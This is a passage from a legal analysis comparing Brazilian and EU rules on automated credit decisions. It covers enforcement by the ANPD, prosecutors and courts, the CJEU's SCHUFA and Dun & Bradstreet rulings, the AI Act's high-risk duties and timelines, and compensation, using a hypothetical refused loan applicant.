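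Still, the agency has more incentive to pursue children's cases, which affect millions of people at once, attract public support and have dates fixed by law. A bank's refusal to explain a loan decision has none of these features. The agency could reduce the risk by reserving a few of its 20 AI activities for credit, hiring and benefits, where a decision can change someone's life.

The change of president could also affect the agency's priorities. Ortunho Junior, president since 2020, left in November 2026, and Iagê Miola is acting president. If the AI bill passes, the agency will take on its role in the SIA. Its present staff might be able to enforce the data law and the children's law, but they would struggle to inspect hiring software across the country as well.

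### Who can act without the ANPD?

Only the ANPD can impose the LGPD's administrative sanctions, but prosecutors, public defenders, consumer agencies, associations and individuals can act without its permission. Puchta (2026) argues in *Além das multas* that the agency's strength depends on its structure, its technical capacity and whether people know their rights. Public awareness of these rights matters even more in court, because judges act only when somebody sues.

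Federal, state and labour prosecutors can open a civil inquiry and demand documents. The 1985 law on public civil actions makes it a crime to withhold technical data that prosecutors need for a lawsuit. They can negotiate a binding commitment with the company or sue. In Paraná, state prosecutors sued over the school system in 2025, before the ANPD suspended it. In 2024, federal prosecutors and the consumer organisation Idec sued WhatsApp over its 2021 privacy policy and asked for R$1.7 billion. They also sued the ANPD because they objected to how it had handled its own investigation.

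Prosecutors can therefore partly make up for a slow agency, but they choose their own cases and have many other duties.

The Procons, Brazil's consumer protection bodies, handle individual complaints faster than the ANPD is likely to. But few have staff who can test a scoring model, so they are more useful for getting an answer than for checking whether it is true.

Public defenders can bring a public civil action, and so can associations that are at least a year old and exist to protect the interests concerned. The LGPD expressly allows collective claims, including for compensation, and associations do not normally pay the other side's legal fees if they lose.

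In an early case about AI, Idec sued ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, over cameras in advertising panels that estimated passengers' age, gender and emotions. It filed the lawsuit in 2018, before the ANPD existed and before the LGPD took effect. A judge awarded R$100,000 in collective damages in 2021, and the state appeals court raised this to R$500,000 in 2023. Five years is slow, but the ANPD's record gives little reason to wait for the agency instead.

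In the refused-loan case, a class action could begin with several applicants telling Idec that the bank refused them after they moved to a poor district. Idec sues and asks the judge to appoint an expert, who examines the model confidentially and compares applicants with similar incomes and payment histories. If the bank approved 70% of these applicants in richer districts and 45% in poorer ones, it would have to justify the gap, for example by showing that default rates differed just as much.

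If the bank lost, the court could declare it liable and order it to remove the criterion. Each applicant could then use that judgment to claim her own loss without proving discrimination again. She would still have to prove that she was affected and what the refusal cost her. The Supreme Federal Court struck down a territorial limit on such judgments in 2021, so a ruling can now protect people across the country.

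The examination would do much of what an Article 20 audit is supposed to do, and the judge could order it even if an employee had confirmed each refusal. But Idec first has to find enough rejected applicants to suspect a pattern. Collective damages for harm to society, like the ANPD's fines, go to a public fund, so the applicants receive only what they prove they lost.

Silva and colleagues found that drivers and account holders already use Article 20 in court. A judge can restore an account, order an explanation and award compensation. The ANPD cannot award compensation, so court is the better choice for someone who has lost an income.

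Lawsuits do less to change a company's practices. If a platform wrongly blocks 1,000 drivers, 50 of them sue and 30 win R$10,000 each, the platform pays R$300,000, which may be less than it would cost to review every block properly. The other 970 drivers get nothing. The ANPD's capacity still matters, even though people can sue without it, mainly because a regulator could order the platform to reopen all 1,000 cases.

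The loan applicant can combine these routes, and a bank's failure to answer the ANPD or the Procon would be useful evidence in court. To help other applicants too, she can also send her documents to prosecutors or a consumer association, because a single refusal proves little until someone compares it with others.

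## How does the European Union assign the same responsibilities?

If the woman whose bank refused her a loan lived in Germany, the bank would need a legal justification for letting software decide and would have to offer her a human reviewer. She could also demand a fuller explanation than in Brazil. But if the refusal was wrong and cost her money, compensation would probably be harder to get.

Two European Union (EU) laws contain most of the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data, including in automated decisions. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, but its duties for credit scoring do not begin until December 2027.

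### A ban with exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. The limits are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

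Unlike EU law, Article 20 of the LGPD lets the bank automate the decision by default and gives the applicant only a later review, with no guarantee of a human reviewer. The difference is smaller in everyday lending, because a German bank that relies on consent can also reject an application within seconds and wait for the applicant to complain. But the German bank must be able to show which exception it is using, and it must tell the applicant about the automated decision and its logic when it collects her data. A Brazilian bank needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as credit protection.

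Brazil's rule is wider in one respect, because the effect on the person need not be significant.

EU lenders must also follow the newer Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing. This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee click to confirm a refusal. The lender must also tell rejected applicants that it used automated processing. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Brazil has no such rule in force. The closest is a consumer bill that a Chamber committee approved in June 2026.

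### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the authority to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

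The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and the credit agency SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The effect on the loan applicant, OQ, was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the score works.

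The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was legal, which depended on whether a German statute authorised it with adequate safeguards. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts.

Suppose again that a credit bureau scores the Brazilian applicant at 540 and her bank refuses almost everyone below 600. A court applying SCHUFA would find that the bureau had made an automated decision, even if an employee at the bank confirmed the refusal. The bureau would then need an exception to the ban. Without her explicit consent, it could argue that the score was necessary for her contract with the bank, or rely on Law 12.414, Brazil's law on payment databases. The second argument would probably fail, because Law 12.414 does not require the review it offers to involve a person.

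The result is less certain if the bank runs the scoring program itself. The CJEU's concern about a gap arose because three parties were involved, whereas this bank both produces the score and makes the decision. The broad meaning of "decision" would still help the applicant. Guidelines that European regulators revised in 2018 would also help, because they require human involvement to be meaningful and not a token gesture.

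"Draws strongly" is also open to dispute. A bank that read the files of low scorers and approved 40% of them could argue that the score was only one factor.

The ruling does not bind Brazilian courts, and in 2014 the Superior Court of Justice started from the opposite position, holding that credit scoring is lawful without consent. But a Brazilian judge could adopt the ruling's argument about the gap, since Article 20 expressly covers decisions that define a credit profile. The bureau would then owe the applicant a review and the criteria behind her score, but it would not need special permission to calculate scores.

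### How much must the company explain?

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the case papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and a federal court agreed in 2019 that the company had not done so. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

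CK then had to go to court again because the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who thought the agency owed her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

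In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives a person a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because most people could not use them. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and the company cannot avoid explaining this because its system is too complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

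That kind of explanation would help the Brazilian applicant who lost a deposit on a flat see what to contest. In that example, the model wrongly marked down people who had renegotiated their debts. A bureau might satisfy Article 20 of the LGPD by saying that it considers payment history and existing debts. Under the CJEU ruling, it might have to tell her that she would have passed the cut-off if she had never renegotiated her card debt.

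Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must also give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides whether it must stay secret. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In Brazil, a bank that claims secrecy can withhold its criteria, and the applicant can force a review of that claim only by going to court.

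The two women whose cases established these rights faced long delays. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. CK won her case in October 2019 but was still trying to enforce the judgment in February 2025.

### Would the Digital Omnibus weaken Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act have passed, but those to the GDPR have not.

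The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a permission, stating that a company may automate a decision in the three exceptional cases. It also wanted to specify that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators read "necessary" strictly, and a human can almost always assess a loan application, so lenders have little room to use the contract exception. The Commission's version would give them a secure basis for automating. A critic could object that it would reduce the ban to a formality, because almost every lender is deciding whether to enter a contract.

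Governments in the Council of the EU, which negotiates laws with the European Parliament, removed the changes to Article 22 from an early text but had partly restored them by May. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, the article again begins with the right not to be subject to an automated decision. But an explanatory recital keeps the Commission's main point, that a company may automate a decision a human could also take. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. The draft keeps the right to human intervention.

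The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises its rules on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not discuss Article 22, so the May draft shows where the talks were heading but not necessarily how they ended. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), EU leaders had wanted agreement on all the pending packages by the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree, the current Article 22 and the CJEU's rulings apply.

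If the May draft became law, EU rules would move closer to Brazil's, because a lender could automate decisions freely and leave corrections for later. The two systems would still differ on human review.

### The AI Act's tiers and duties

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets extensive duties for high-risk uses and requires companies to disclose others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. It does not regulate most other systems. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose a systemic risk.

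The Act lists credit scoring as high risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. A provider, the Act's term for a developer, can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. Predicting whether someone will repay is profiling, so the exemption doesn't cover programs that do this. In Brazil, the Senate text doesn't name credit scoring and makes the risk assessment voluntary.

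In the loan case, the software company would have to manage the program's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the program so that people can supervise it. Before selling the program, the company would have to check that it met these requirements and declare that it did. For credit scoring, the company can do the check itself, which weakens the safeguard.

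The bank, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system. It would also have to monitor the results, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them. Before first use, it would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, which the Act requires of few private companies, including banks that score credit. The Brazilian bill holds deployers to "reasonable efforts" for many of these duties and may not require an impact assessment from a bank that only uses a system.

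Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but a human may have made it, so the right would also cover cases where an employee clicks to approve the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The AI Act does not give the person a right to contest the result or have a human review it, but the GDPR and the consumer credit directive do.

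### Which dates are now in force?

The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies more time to write the technical standards that providers can follow to show that they comply.

| Date | What applies |
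|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned uses |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, and the duty to mark synthetic content for generators that were already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

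AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the changes that took effect this December. The duties for credit assessment and other uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review confirms. The duty to tell applicants about a high-risk system also has a fixed date, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

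The starting date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose dates the amendment moved, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A bank could answer that no system counts as high risk until the classification rules apply.

The amendments kept credit scoring on the list. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, counts the stricter rules for credit scoring among the protections that remain, but describes other changes as significant setbacks. The amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help applicants, because a lender that cannot look at their ethnic origin will struggle to find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group.

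### Who enforces, and how large are the fines?

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Each must handle the complaints it receives, and the CJEU confirmed in the SCHUFA case that courts can fully review its decisions on them. Complainants therefore have more leverage over these authorities than over the ANPD, which uses complaints mainly to choose which companies to inspect.

National authorities also enforce most of the AI Act. The financial supervisor will normally be the authority for AI that banks use in their financial services, so a German bank would answer to one regulator for its scoring model and another for the applicant's data. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments give it a larger enforcement role. The SIA in the Brazilian bill divides the work similarly, except that the data protection agency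 would coordinate the system.

The EU's maximum fines are much higher than Brazil's. A company that violates Article 22 of the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the high-risk duties in the AI Act, the limit is €15 million or 3%. A banking group with a worldwide turnover of R$50 billion a year could be fined up to R$2 billion under the GDPR, 40 times the Brazilian maximum of R$50 million for one infringement.

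### Who pays for a wrong refusal in Europe?

The AI Act contains no rules on compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany it. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Victims would still have had to establish fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

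The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and expressly includes software, so AI developers count as manufacturers. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

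The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely economic loss, and its recitals add that discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability. The applicant who was refused a loan and lost a R$20,000 deposit would therefore have no claim under it, however defective the scoring model was. If a program that ranks emergency patients sent a man with a heart attack to the slow queue, his injuries would be covered.

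The loan applicant would have to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR or on national law. Article 82 lets a person claim compensation for financial and moral damage caused by a violation, such as scoring her without a valid exception. The CJEU held in 2023 that a violation alone is not enough, so she must show that it caused her actual harm. It also held that liability depends on fault, which the law presumes unless the company proves otherwise. Where several companies are responsible, she can collect the whole sum from any of them.

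A Brazilian consumer is better off than a European one because she can rely on strict liability for defective services. The Senate's version of the AI bill would also ease her burden of proof when an AI system is too hard to examine. The EU has a similar rule for defective products, but it abandoned a proposed directive that would have eased the burden of proof in other AI cases.

### The two systems side by side

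| Question | European Union | Brazil, in force | Brazil's AI bill (passed by the Senate only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main rights? | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score that a lender relies on strongly | A solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | An effect from a high-risk system, even if a human decided |
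| Is there a right to human review? | Yes, and in consumer credit even if the decision was only partly automated | No, since the 2019 veto | Yes, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |
| What must the company explain? | The procedure and principles it actually applied; an authority or court weighs trade secrets | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrecy | Enough to understand the result, subject to trade secrecy |
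| Is credit scoring high risk? | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 | No such category | Not named, but regulators could add it |
| Who bears the burden of proof in a claim for harm? | The victim proves harm and its cause; under the GDPR the company must disprove fault | In consumer cases the company must disprove a defect; the judge may reverse the rest | The judge must reverse it if the victim is at a disadvantage or proof is too burdensome |
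| What is the maximum fine? | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (GDPR); €15 million or 3% (high-risk duties); the higher figure applies | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infringement | The same as in force |
| Who regulates? | Data protection authorities, financial supervisors and the AI Office | ANPD, consumer agencies and sector regulators | ANPD and sector regulators, joined in the SIA |

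### Did Brazil copy Europe?

Brazil's rules largely follow the EU's in their vocabulary and in how the AI bill sorts systems, but much less in who owes what to the person affected.

The LGPD borrows the concepts of controllers, processors and legitimate interests from the GDPR, and the AI bill follows the EU's AI Act in banning some uses, listing high-risk ones and setting rules on systemic risk. Some of the bill's wording seems to come from European drafts that the EU later changed. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The final AI Act extends the ban to private companies, but the Senate text still covers only public bodies. The bill's overly broad ban on predicting crime resembles the version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023. The EU later limited that ban to predictions based solely on profiling or on personality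 traits, and the Chamber could adopt the same limit if it amends the bill.

Individual rights have a more mixed history. Brazil's right to have an automated credit decision reviewed dates from Law 12.414 of 2011, seven years before the GDPR applied. European law may still have influenced it, because a 1995 EU directive already had a rule against solely automated decisions. But Brazil provided a right to review instead of a ban like Europe's, and the 2019 veto widened the difference.

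The AI bill's rights to an explanation, contestation and human review are even less likely to have been copied from the AI Act. The jurists' commission included such rights in its draft of December 2022, when the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no comparable right for affected people. The European Parliament added the right to an explanation to its version only in June 2023. The AI Act still gives people less than the bill would.

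In 2020 the European Parliament recommended that compensation for harm from AI rest on strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for others. The Commission did not propose this, but the 2023 text of Brazil's bill contained almost the same scheme. Brazil's Senate dropped it in December 2024, about two months before the Commission announced that it would withdraw its own milder proposal.

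The Senate also moved away from the European approach by leaving credit scoring off its high-risk list, though both the AI Act and the 2023 text classed it as high risk. Gomes was right to call his text less precautionary than the European approach, since a provider in the EU must show that a high-risk system complies before selling it. This is the difference that matters most for the loan applicant, because in Europe someone would at least have had to test the model for bias before it scored her.

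### What the adequacy decisions cover

In January 2026 the EU and Brazil each recognised the other's data protection as adequate. Companies can now send personal data between the two without additional safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. For example, a Portuguese bank can use a data centre in São Paulo much as it would use one in Madrid.

To recognise a country, the Commission must find that its protection as a whole is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not be identical on every point. Brazil met that test without a right to a human reviewer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had welcomed the plan to recognise Brazil in November 2025, but asked the Commission to examine several points more closely, including how far commercial secrecy limits transparency there.

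The EU's decision does not cover data processed exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, which the LGPD also largely excludes. The Commission will review the decision after four years and can suspend it if protection in Brazil deteriorates.

The decisions do not transfer rights from one system to the other. If the Portuguese bank hires a firm in São Paulo to score a customer in Lisbon, the customer keeps her rights under Article 22, because the GDPR still binds the bank. If she later moved to São Paulo and applied to a Brazilian lender, the lender could easily obtain her Portuguese payment history. But if its program refused her, she would have only Article 20 and Brazilian credit law to rely on.

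Adequacy also has no effect on the AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells a system in the EU, wherever they are based. A Brazilian company that sells scoring software to the Portuguese bank will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, even if Brazil still has no AI law.
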